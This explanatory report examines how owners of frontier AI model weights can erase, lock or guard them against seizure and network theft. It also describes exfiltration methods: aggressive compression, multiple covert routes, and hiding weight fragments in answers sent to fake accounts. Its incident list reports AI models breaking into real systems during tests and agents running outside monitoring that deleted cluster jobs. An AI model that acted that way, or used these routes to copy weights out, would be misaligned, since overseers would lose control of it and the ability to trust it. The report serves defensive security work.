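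Cryptographic erasure works only if every copy of the key is destroyed. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* warns against relying on it when keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is highly confident about where the copies are and who manages them. According to NIST's announcement, the final version (2025) clarifies when keys managed outside the drive may be acceptable.

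According to BitRaser, a company that sells erasure software, the final version calls for encryption with at least 128 bits of security strength. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 trillion years.

Finally, the drive must carry out the erase command, and the owner must be able to confirm that it did. Confirming this is hard because an encrypted file looks the same whether or not its key still exists. In the January webinar *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard (2026) still listed what constitutes "proof" of sanitisation as an open question.

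The Open Compute Project (OCP, 2025), an industry group that shares hardware designs for data centres, reports that cloud providers destroy old drives by default because they generally do not trust the drives' own erase functions. Huffman and Prewitt (2024), of Google and Microsoft, told a storage conference that drive encryption varies in quality and is tedious to audit.

OCP's L.O.C.K. is an open design for the part of a drive that manages its encryption keys. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it. The drive derives its keys partly from a secret stored in fuses, tiny electrical links that it can blow but not restore. To erase everything, it blows every fuse that holds the secret and can then report that it has done so. OCP designed L.O.C.K. to withstand a state that steals a drive and takes it apart.

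Each drive has between 4 and 16 sets of these fuses, so an owner can't use them freely in drills. But the keys also depend on a second secret, held in rewritable memory, and erasing either secret makes the data unreadable. Staff could rehearse by erasing the rewritable secret. In a real emergency, the drive has to erase that secret before blowing the fuses, which is slower and involves restarting the drive.

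### Could the encryption fail later?

A captor can keep an encrypted file for decades and wait for someone to find a weakness in the cipher. The owner can't re-encrypt that copy, so the cipher has to stay secure for as long as the weights matter. That period may be short, because a frontier model loses much of its value as newer models overtake it, but dangerous knowledge encoded in the weights could remain dangerous for longer.

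AI has recently made such weaknesses easier to find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a new attack, found with one of the company's models, on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that the attack applies to AES-128 with seven rounds of scrambling. The full cipher uses ten rounds with 128-bit keys and fourteen with 256-bit keys, so the attack does not threaten encrypted weights, but it is a reason to choose 256-bit keys.

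On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and urged everyone to move to them faster. These standards replace the methods that computers use to exchange keys and sign messages, not ciphers such as AES, so the problem probably lies in key exchange and the encrypted file itself is probably safe.

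The key exchange method still matters when an owner sends keys over a network. A spy who recorded the transfer of a data key and later broke the method protecting it would have a copy of the key that the owner could not erase. L.O.C.K. drives can receive keys under ML-KEM, one of the post-quantum standards, or under an older method. An owner setting up such a system now has good reason to require ML-KEM.

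There is also a limit on how much data one key should protect. Most self-encrypting drives use a form of AES called XTS. According to Chandramouli and colleagues, the 2025 revision of the XTS standard recommends at most 1 tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) per key and forbids more than 256 tebibytes. The example model would need two data keys to stay within the recommendation. One master key can protect both, so the second data key need not slow the erasure.

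### How a module erases its own keys

A device with tamper response automatically erases its secrets when it senses physical interference. The American government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. A table by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) lists their physical requirements. Level 2 requires only that tampering leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the device must detect and respond to someone opening its covers or doors. Level 4 extends this to an envelope around the whole device, and the device must also protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. *Physical Security*, a white paper by the chipmaker AMD, describes the required response as immediately zeroising (erasing) every unprotected secret.

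The envelope is usually a fine mesh of electrical conductors. A circuit inside constantly measures the mesh's resistance, which changes if a drill or blade cuts a conductor. The circuit then clears the memory that holds the keys. The circuit must work even when the device is unplugged, so it needs a battery. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) notes that the battery shortens the device's life and makes the device more sensitive to its environment.

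The IBM 4770, a card that plugs into a server, shows how this works in a commercial product. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates it at Level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, with a sunset date of 21 September 2026. According to IBM (2023), the card clears its key memory in less than a millisecond if any of these things happen:

- something penetrates the mesh
- the temperature falls below about −38°C or rises above about 90°C
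- the supply voltage goes far too high
- the battery falls below about 2.4 volts

The card never works again after such an erasure. Under milder conditions, such as an operating temperature just above 83°C, it keeps its keys and stops working until the conditions pass.

These triggers would be useful in a capture but could also go off by accident. A server room fire or a careless battery change might erase the keys. The manual for an earlier IBM card, reproduced on ManualsLib, warns users never to remove battery power because this permanently disables the card. An owner who relied on one card and had no backup key could lose the model if the battery ran out.

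Some newer designs need no battery because they derive the key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, which the device measures each time it starts. Breaking the enclosure changes the measurements, so the key can't be recreated. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this approach for AI hardware because it protects a device even when the device is off. Engineers still have to make the enclosure sensitive enough to detect an attack without letting ordinary temperature changes alter the key.

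There is little independent evidence about how reliably any of these devices work. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) explains that companies do most of the design and testing, so there are few public sources. It cites research in which attackers bypassed a chip's tamper detection by probing the chip from the back. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counts only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating and finds little public information about their defences. It attributes this to the secrecy common in hardware security, where attackers have more of an advantage than in cryptography.

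A certificate shows that a laboratory checked a device against the standard. It does not show how likely the device is to fail to erase its keys in an attack, or to erase them for no reason. An owner could test this directly, but each successful test ruins a module. Even if all 30 modules tested erased their keys, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

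Tamper response also can't detect that captors have taken the building. If they leave the module closed and keep the servers running, the module may go on supplying data keys as usual. Something else has to trigger the erasure, unless the module is designed to stop working without the owner's continued approval.

### Three places to keep the key

An owner can keep the master key on site and destroy it in an emergency, keep it elsewhere and cut off the site's access to it, or give the site a short-lived key that expires unless the owner renews it. These designs behave differently when an attack cuts off power, communications or staff.

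| Design | Power fails | Communications fail | Staff are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key destroyed on site | Tamper response works on battery, but the module may not accept commands | Staff on site can still erase it | The key survives unless a sensor or a remote command triggers erasure |
| Key held elsewhere | Drives lock and stay locked | Restarted drives stay locked, but running ones stay readable | People elsewhere can still refuse the key |
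| Short-lived key | Drives lock and stay locked | The key expires | The key expires unless renewal is automatic |

The table assumes that in the second and third designs, the site holds its keys only in memory that loses its contents without power.

Destroying the key on site is the fastest method and doesn't depend on a network. IBM's card can erase its keys when it detects tampering or when an administrator commands it to. But someone has to give that command, and the card normally draws its power from the server. To erase keys during a blackout, a site needs a backup supply for the server or a separate battery-powered switch that triggers the tamper response.

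If the key is held elsewhere, stolen drives are useless without anyone on site having to act. L.O.C.K. supports this by letting several parties each hold an access key that the drive needs before it can read the data. A remote service can send that key to the drive encrypted, without revealing it to the server. The drive never stores it permanently, and clears its working keys when it loses power. Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per I/O Security Subsystem Class (SSC) Specification FAQ* (2024) describes another type of drive that uses keys supplied by the server it is attached to, so the owner can manage them separately from the drive.

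This design works particularly well against confiscation by a host government. Local employees can't hand over the keys because they don't have them, and the owner, in another country, can refuse to provide them. The design is weaker against captors who keep the machines running. Once a drive has received its keys, it can keep using them until it loses power or gets a command to clear them. If the captors have cut the network, the owner can't send that command.

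A short-lived key deals with this gap. The site's module receives permission to use the key for a fixed time, and erases the key if no renewal arrives. Suppose each permission lasts 10 minutes and the owner renews it every 2 minutes. If an attacker cuts the connection, the module erases the key 8 to 10 minutes later. This would barely be soon enough in a data centre whose doors and guards can hold off an assault for 10 minutes.

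A shorter permission would leave the attacker less time but would also make the service more likely to be interrupted. With the figures above, any network fault longer than 8 minutes could lock the drives. A lockout is much less serious than losing the model, because the owner still has the key elsewhere and can send it again. The module also needs a clock that captors can't stop or set back, so the clock must be inside the tamper-responding enclosure.

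Each renewal of the key should depend on a new decision or on signals from the site, such as guards reporting in. If a distant computer renews the key automatically whenever it gets a request, captors who leave the network connected will keep getting renewals. But if a person has to approve each renewal, someone must always be on duty, and will probably start approving requests without thinking.

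The designs work best together. L.O.C.K. combines the outside party's key with the secrets inside the drive, so losing either one makes the data unreadable. Staff can erase the drive's secrets while people elsewhere withhold the outside key. If each measure had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. But real failures would often be related, since cutting the power or the network can defeat several measures at once.

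Each site should have its own master key, so that the owner can permanently destroy one site's key without affecting copies of the model elsewhere. After a capture, the owner should also destroy the remote copy of that site's key, because a captor with the encrypted drives would have a strong reason to try to steal it.

### Breaking the drives

Physical destruction works even on a drive that no longer accepts commands, but it is slow. Staff have to find the right drives among thousands, pull them out and destroy them one at a time. Suppose a site has 1,000 drives that may hold weights, and one person with a crushing machine can pull and crush a drive every 20 seconds. The job would take about five and a half hours. Ten people with ten machines would need 33 minutes, which is still longer than the EP-3's crew had between the collision and the landing.

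The draft by Chandramouli and Hibbard warns that bending a drive, cutting it or shooting a hole through it may leave parts that a laboratory can still read. Strong magnets can erase older hard disks but don't reliably work on solid-state drives.

Even shredding has become less reliable. Storage is now so dense that a fragment can hold a lot of data, and the draft advises against shredding or pulverising storage unless it holds only the least sensitive data. The remaining methods are burning the drive, melting it, dissolving it in acid or reducing it to unrecognisable particles, and most are dangerous to do in a hurry. Circuit boards give off toxic smoke when they burn, and a fire hot enough to melt drives could spread through a server room with people inside. Bucher turned down thermite because of similar risks.

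So physical destruction makes more sense after cryptographic erasure than in place of it. Once the keys are gone, staff can use any remaining time to break the drives that failed to confirm the erasure. They would have far fewer drives to break, and could leave before finishing if staying became too dangerous.

### What this changes from 1968, and what it doesn't

The Pueblo's crew needed more time for every extra document they had to destroy. With encryption, the time needed does not depend on the amount of material. A single command could make 2 terabytes of weights unreadable in less time than a sailor would take to tear up one codebook, and it would not require strength, an open deck or deep water.

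Encryption could also give the owner a better record of what was destroyed than the Pueblo's crew could give NSA. If drives reported their own erasure, the owner could know within minutes which copies were safe. Those reports would have to leave the building before the network failed, and the owner would have to trust the hardware that produced them.

Forgotten copies are as much of a problem now as they were on the Pueblo, which still carried November keys that were overdue for destruction. A researcher might save an unencrypted checkpoint to a test server and never delete it, and erasing the master key would leave that file readable. The owner can only prevent this beforehand, by searching for stray copies and stopping software from writing unencrypted weights to any drive.

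A spy who has already copied the keys can also defeat the method, as John Walker did in 1968. The L.O.C.K. design guards against this, because a stolen copy of an outside party's key is useless once the drive has erased its own part of the secret, which should never have left the drive. Walker could copy a whole key list because the Navy needed people to handle it. But the design protects only the drive's own encryption, so a spy who copied the weights while a server was reading them would need no key.

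Owners also keep spare keys on purpose, because losing the only key to a model would be as bad as losing the model. They can do this safely by splitting the key into shares and giving them to different people. IBM's card supports Shamir's secret sharing, in which any k of the n shares can rebuild the key, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. When k is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on that line. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share is compatible with every possible key.

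Suppose an owner makes five shares, any three of which can rebuild the key. If two are in a safe at the captured site, the captors need only one more, from a custodian they might bribe or arrest. If none are there, they need three. The owner can also end the risk by destroying any three shares, as long as nobody has copied them, because the remaining two can't rebuild the key.

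## What stays exposed while the model is running?

Erasing a storage key has no effect on a running model, because the accelerators already hold a decrypted copy of the weights in memory. To destroy that copy, the owner has to clear the memory of every machine or cut its power. Some accelerators can hide the weights from whoever controls the server, but their makers do not claim that this protection stops attackers who take the hardware apart.

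### Thousands of readable copies

Accelerators need decrypted weights because methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025).

A large site holds many readable copies. NVIDIA's specification for a 100-megawatt data centre lists 40,000 of its Rubin accelerators with 12 petabytes of memory in total, or 0.3 terabytes each. The 2-terabyte example model would need at least seven accelerators, and an eighth would leave room for working data. If the whole site served only this model, with eight accelerators per copy, it would hold 5,000 copies.

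Captors need only one complete set of weights, and they could assemble it from several groups. Suppose that every group splits the weights into the same eight parts, and that an emergency command fails to clear one accelerator in 1,000, at random. About 40 accelerators would keep their contents, roughly five for each part. The chance that at least one copy of every part survives is then

(1 − 0.999^5,000)^8 ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

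If the command failed on only one accelerator in 10,000, the chance would be less than 0.1 per cent. But real failures would tend to cluster. A Rubin rack contains 72 accelerators, enough to hold nine copies of the model, so a single rack that missed the command could give captors the whole model.

The servers' ordinary memory may also contain weights. The weight file usually passes through it on the way from storage to the accelerators, and operating systems commonly keep recently read files in spare memory to avoid reading them from storage again.

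### Clearing a machine in use

An emergency procedure would have to do the following on each machine:

1. Stop the model and prevent the machine from loading it again.
2. Overwrite the accelerators' memory and the server's own.
3. Erase any data keys and session keys (temporary keys that encrypt traffic inside the machine).
4. Report the result to someone outside the building.
5. Cut the power.

Stopping the model is not enough, because the software may only mark the memory as free and leave the contents there until another program needs the space. Overwriting it could be very fast. VentureBeat puts the memory speed of a Rubin accelerator at about 22 terabytes a second, so at best the overwriting would take

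0.3 terabytes ÷ 22 terabytes per second ≈ 0.014 seconds

All the accelerators could do this at once, so 5,000 copies wouldn't have to take longer than one. Most of the delay would come from getting the command to every machine and interrupting its work. A machine that had crashed or lost its network connection might never receive the command.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's hardware destroys the session keys when a protected virtual machine shuts down or the accelerator resets. This prevents captors from using the keys to decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. But if the weights are in the accelerator's memory unencrypted, erasing the keys doesn't protect them, and they stay readable until something overwrites them or the memory loses power.

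Cutting the power works even on a machine that does not respond to commands, but it has to include the backup supply. Data centres have batteries and generators that keep the machines on if the mains fail, so captors who cut the mains could find the model still running. If there is time, the power cut should come last, because a machine without power cannot overwrite its memory or report that it has done so.

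### How long memory keeps its contents

A computer's main memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the machine keeps refreshing it. The 2008 study *Lest We Remember* made it widely known that this loss is not instant, by showing that memory kept its contents for several seconds at room temperature, even after someone removed it from the computer. Cooling slows the leak. *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023) reports that when a chip was cooled to −50°C in the 2008 study, 99.9 per cent of its data was intact minutes later. Attacks that exploit this delay are called cold-boot attacks.

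Newer memory often loses its contents faster, but not always. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) describes the firmware company's tests of 12 laptop and desktop modules at about 18–19°C. Most had lost nearly everything useful within about three seconds, and the three desktop modules of the newer DDR5 type lost it at once. The exception was a 4-gigabyte DDR4 module. Only about 6 per cent of its bits had changed after 20 seconds, and it took two minutes to reach 50 per cent, when the contents are no better than random. A larger module from the same product family lost almost everything immediately, so an owner can't predict the result from the brand. The company ran each series of tests only once.

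No one appears to have published measurements of how long current server or accelerator memory keeps data after a power cut. 3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) reports an attempt to test a server board with error-correcting memory, the type that servers generally use. The attempt gave no usable result because such a machine overwrites its memory when it starts. The overwriting would also thwart captors who restarted the same machine, but not necessarily those who moved the memory modules to a different one.

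The closest evidence for accelerators comes from *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues, 2023), which tested HBM2, an older generation of the stacked memory that accelerators use. The researchers left the power on but stopped refreshing the memory. On average, 0.013 per cent of bits had failed after 1.17 seconds and 0.134 per cent after 10.53 seconds. At the higher rate, about 98 per cent of 16-bit weights would still be exactly right. But a real power cut could be more destructive. The desktop DDR5 modules lost everything at once, which suggests that switching off and restarting can scramble memory faster than leakage alone.

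Accelerator memory would also be harder for captors to reach than a server's removable memory modules, because it is sealed in the same package as the processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) write in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's protections, that opening such a package to probe it is difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Other research makes it unwise to rely on that difficulty. *Chypothermia* (2026) presents a laboratory attack that reads the memory of extremely cold chips without running any software on them. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack on the small memories inside processors, which normally lose their contents almost immediately when power is cut. A device that stores keys in these small memories should therefore actively erase the keys rather than rely on a power cut.

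3mdeb recommends waiting two minutes after shutting down an ordinary computer before leaving it unattended. Without a better figure, a data centre could use the same one, and its doors and guards would then have to keep attackers out for two minutes after the power went off. Hardware could shorten the wait. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory that deletes its contents whenever it powers on, so captors could not read them by moving the memory to another machine.

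### How confidential inference works

Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate or encrypt data during processing and to prove to outsiders what software is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls the server, its operating system and its network, which is roughly the position of someone who has just captured a data centre. In their design, the weights are readable only inside a protected area called an enclave.

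1. The owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. The server starts an enclave containing a program that loads and runs models. The program holds no secrets, so the owner and the cloud company can both inspect its code.
3. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and a temporary public key. This step is called attestation.
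4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If the software is on its approved list, the service encrypts the file's key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can read it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model, on an accelerator that is also within the protected boundary.

Attestation also covers NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the accelerator releases its session keys only after the whole chain of checks succeeds.

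The design gives an owner some control from a distance. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for especially risky models, the key service could stay offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Like a storage key held elsewhere, this would lock out captors who restarted a server but would not stop a copy already running.

The key service can also sit inside the enclave itself, and according to the paper, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively demand this. One way to do it is to keep the key only in the enclave's encrypted memory. Cutting the power would then destroy both the key and the decrypted weights, which is what an owner would want during a capture. An ordinary power failure would do the same, so the owner would need another copy of the model elsewhere, encrypted with a different key.

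A list of approved software is only as reliable as the people who control it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a cloud administrator's account, edits the key service's rules and decrypts the weights without touching the enclave. An employee arrested at a captured site might be forced to make the same change, if their account allowed it.

Confidential computing also does not stop captors from leaving the machines on. They might be able to send the model questions and read its answers for as long as it ran. This access would be much less valuable than the weights, since they could not copy the model or strip out its safety training, but it could still matter for a model with dangerous knowledge. An owner could limit this access by making the enclave shut down unless it receives regular renewals, as with a short-lived storage key.

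### Which accelerators support it

In a survey from early 2026, the blogger elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, found that only NVIDIA appeared to offer confidential computing on the accelerator itself. The protection varies between products:

- **NVIDIA Hopper**, including the H100: the hardware controls who may read the attached memory but does not encrypt it. Traffic between accelerators is also unencrypted.
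- **NVIDIA Blackwell** for data centres: traffic between accelerators is encrypted. Sources disagree about the attached memory.
- **NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell**: traffic to the attached memory is encrypted, according to NVIDIA's release notes, but each protected virtual machine can use only one accelerator, too few for the example model.
- **NVIDIA Rubin**: NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes protection across a whole rack, including memory, without specifying whether the memory is encrypted.
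- **AMD Instinct**: protection depends on the server's main processor and the link to it, because the accelerator has no enclave of its own.
- **Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium**: neither had equivalent protection on the chip, although both companies protect the surrounding systems.

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the attached memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Blackwell introduced this encryption, but includes no test of it because no cloud company yet offered the feature. *CloakLM*, published in June 2026, says the weights sit there unencrypted because encrypting them would slow every calculation too much. *CloakLM* is probably right. It is more recent, and Nertney and Mandakolathur mention encrypted links between accelerators as an improvement in Blackwell but do not mention encrypted attached memory. Until NVIDIA settles the question, an owner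 should assume that anyone who gets past the access controls can read the memory.

If the memory were encrypted, an owner could make it unreadable by erasing a key inside the chip, and captors would gain nothing by cooling the memory. With access control alone, the owner has to clear the weights from memory.

### The attacks of 2025 and the makers' replies

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company defeated the memory encryption that Intel and AMD server processors use for confidential computing. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they extracted attestation signing keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date security. They could then forge an attestation for software running with no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's checks this way, because NVIDIA's system relies on the server's main processor.

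The attack required physical access to a server, control of its operating system and less than $1,000 of equipment, much of it second-hand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes it as a three-minute attack. He adds that two other attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared a month earlier but worked only on machines with older memory.

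The manufacturers did not promise a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are outside what its product covers. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats physical attacks as out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a software update could not change the memory encryption in existing processors. In separate guidance, Intel advises customers to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

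NVIDIA had promised somewhat more protection. Two months before the TEE.fail attack became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that the company aimed to protect against "basic physical attacks", including eavesdropping on the connection to a server's memory, but not against sophisticated ones. *TEE.fail* showed that an attack of the kind NVIDIA called basic could defeat the processors on which its protection depends.

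The makers' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, whose machines sit in guarded buildings. But it offers little reassurance about capture, because capture begins after the guards have failed.

Chuang and colleagues did not read weights out of an accelerator's memory. If a site is captured, the more immediate danger is that the captors could forge an attestation, pose as an approved server and request the key to the weights. The owner should therefore stop releasing keys to the site as soon as the attack begins and permanently reject attestations from its processors, which requires a list of the processors that were there. Chuang and colleagues say that several services are already introducing lists of approved processors, or checks that a machine is in a secure location.

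### Off, idle or serving

The table shows what captors could read from working memory in a sudden seizure, assuming the stored weights are encrypted and the captors cannot get the key.

| State of the machine | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Off for several minutes | Almost certainly nothing | Almost certainly nothing |
| Off for a few seconds | Perhaps much of the weights | Perhaps much of the weights, but harder to reach |
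| On, with memory cleared | Nothing | Nothing |
| Idle, with the model loaded | All the weights | Nothing by approved routes, but perhaps the weights through an advanced physical attack |
| Serving users | All the weights | The same as when idle |

An idle machine is as exposed as a busy one if the model is still loaded. It usually is, because a service keeps the weights in memory between requests so that it can answer at once. An owner could reduce the risk by clearing the weights from machines that are not needed overnight. But reloading the example model from a single drive could take about 17 minutes, so a popular service could clear only the machines it did not expect to need at short notice.

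## Would anyone notice the theft in time?

A thief could copy all the weights over a network before anyone noticed, and erasing the original would then protect nothing. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow the copying from minutes to weeks, which gives the owner a chance to stop it. But cutting the connection usually stops it just as effectively as erasing the weights, without destroying anything. A physical seizure is much harder to miss, though it may give only a few minutes' warning.

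### How long the copying takes

The 2-terabyte example model contains 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

16,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

The table gives the times for slower connections, and for two smaller versions of the same model.

| Connection speed | Full model (2 terabytes) | Four-bit version (500 gigabytes) | Compressed 16-fold (125 gigabytes) |
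|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 28 hours |

Four-bit versions are common, and an owner may already keep one for everyday service. The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, which points out that a thief can compress weights much harder than an owner would. The thief doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly, as an owner does, and can send out a badly damaged model and repair it later with more training.

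In the paper's main experiment, the researchers compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent.

The method may not work as well on a frontier model. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent, although the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as many tokens. They suspect that larger models compress better, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to their original values at 0.1 bits each. But they did not test whether that model could still answer questions. Compression also helps a thief less if the owner stores the weights only in four-bit form.

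### Fragments, side doors and fake customers

A thief can copy the file over several sessions. If an intruder copied three-quarters of it in March and the owner notices the next transfer in June, only a quarter is left to copy.

The owner could try to make such fragments useless by regularly altering the weights in ways that cancel out, so that the model gives the same answers but pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The compression paper tested this and found that a thief can get round it by converting the altered weights to a standard form. The researchers got a single layer working again with little extra training, but rebuilding a whole model this way was much harder.

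A thief can also use several routes at once. IAPS lists the main network, the separate network technicians use to manage the machines, and covert channels. Ten routes carrying 10 megabits a second each move data as fast as one carrying 100, and the traffic on each may look unremarkable.

The compression paper models a subtler method, in which an intruder who controls the servers hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customers. Suppose 200,000 fake accounts each receive ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of each answer's data is stolen material:

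240,000 bits × 200,000 accounts × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day

At that rate the example model would take about nine years to copy, or 208 days after 16-fold compression. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed copy would take four days.

The paper assumes that the owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing the 208-day copy is then 0.999^208, or about 81 per cent. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent, the thief would succeed only 12 per cent of the time. The 0.1 per cent figure was not measured, and the model doesn't account for a thief being easier to spot when copying faster.

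### How long intruders go unnoticed

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports each year how long intruders stay in a network before anyone discovers them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a median of 14 days for the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage the median was 122 days. Intruders using one backdoor, BRICKSTORM, stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. In 48 per cent of cases, the victim did not find the first evidence itself.

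Mandiant (2026) says that some of the longest-lasting intruders hide in devices at the edge of a network, which often lack standard monitoring. These devices include the routers that a thief's copy of the weights might pass through.

In 14 days, a thief could complete every transfer in the table except the full copy at 10 megabits a second, which would be three-quarters done. With 122 days, a thief would need only about 1.5 megabits a second to copy the full model, or 95 kilobits a second with 16-fold compression, which is less than an ordinary MP3 music stream uses.

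These comparisons probably exaggerate the danger to a closely watched developer. Mandiant's cases come from more than 16 industries, and few of the victims would have had one enormous file to guard above all others. Servers that only run a model also behave predictably, so unusual traffic should stand out, although normal swings in demand can hide some of it. The 122 days start at the break-in, and an intruder may spend most of them trying to reach the weights, so an owner who missed the break-in could still catch the copying.

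On the other hand, the medians leave out undiscovered intrusions. A state trying to steal a frontier model would also use better people and tools than the average spy in Mandiant's files. So 122 days is a reasonable guess, perhaps a low one, at how long such a state could stay inside a developer's network. It is much weaker evidence of how long the state could move terabytes out unnoticed.

Some recent incidents at Anthropic show that a security-conscious developer can have blind spots, though nobody stole weights in any of them:

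- Contractors at outside vendors misused a key that gave them access to the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off the company.
- In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems three times during tests. It blamed a misconfigured outside test environment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). According to Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company found out only through a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI.
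- AI agents running outside the company's monitoring deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that staff discovered the agents only because of the deletions.

The last case is the most worrying for weight theft, because copying a file doesn't delete anything. But all three cases were failures to monitor models or contractors, so they are weak evidence about whether Anthropic would notice several terabytes leaving its network.

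### Limits on outgoing traffic

An owner can improve the odds of noticing a theft in time by slowing the copying. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping the total data that can leave the servers running a model. Even an intruder with full control of those servers could then send out no more than the cap. This limit suits weights unusually well because the weights file is far larger than the text customers receive.

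But the cap can't be lower than the customers' own traffic. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces roughly 1 terabyte of text a day. A cap at that level would let a thief send out the 2-terabyte example model in two days.

As a reader of that post objected, a thief who used the whole allowance would block every customer, and somebody would notice. But a careful thief could use only the spare capacity. If the cap were 20 per cent above normal traffic, that would be 0.2 terabytes a day, and copying the full model would take ten days.

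Rinberg and co-authors therefore looked for ways to shrink the legitimate traffic so that the cap could be lower. Using a language model to compress chatbot answers without losing information reduced them to about a tenth of their size. Asking the model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible reduced them to about 3 per cent of their original size, at least for mathematics and programming problems.

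In another experiment, the large model stayed behind the cap and a small model outside sent it ten yes-or-no questions about each problem. The replies take only ten bits per problem, but this method closed between 7 and 72 per cent of the two models' performance gap, depending on the test, so it isn't ready for customers.

With lossless compression, the cap in the example falls to about 0.1 terabytes a day, and a thief who used all of it would need 20 days. But the thief can compress the weights too, and if the 16-fold method worked on this model, the theft would take 30 hours. That is still long enough for an alert owner to respond, whereas the same compressed file would cross an uncapped 10-gigabit connection in under two minutes.

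A cap enforced by software fails if the intruder takes over the equipment that enforces it. The hardware limits in the SL5 draft should avoid this, and the draft's *Security Architecture* chapter presents them as a safeguard that works even if other measures fail. The draft does not yet say how low the limits should be, and *Open Questions* lists this as unsettled.

### What Anthropic has deployed

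Anthropic announced "preliminary" limits of this kind in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company's systems can block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights. Anthropic expected the limits to fall over time until a thief would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. In a fuller report, it called the limits experimental and a step towards putting weights on networks with no outside connection.

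The company combines the limits with other measures that make theft easier to notice. Any employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Access without a matching request should therefore stand out. The company also sets up honeypots, which are decoy systems that only an intruder would have reason to touch. A honeypot could give a warning before any copying starts.

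In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the traffic limits first among ten notable controls and said they make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. The August report also lists ten controls, but according to rud.is, Anthropic redacted caveats to six of them. Both reports say the protections are not meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and the August report adds that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

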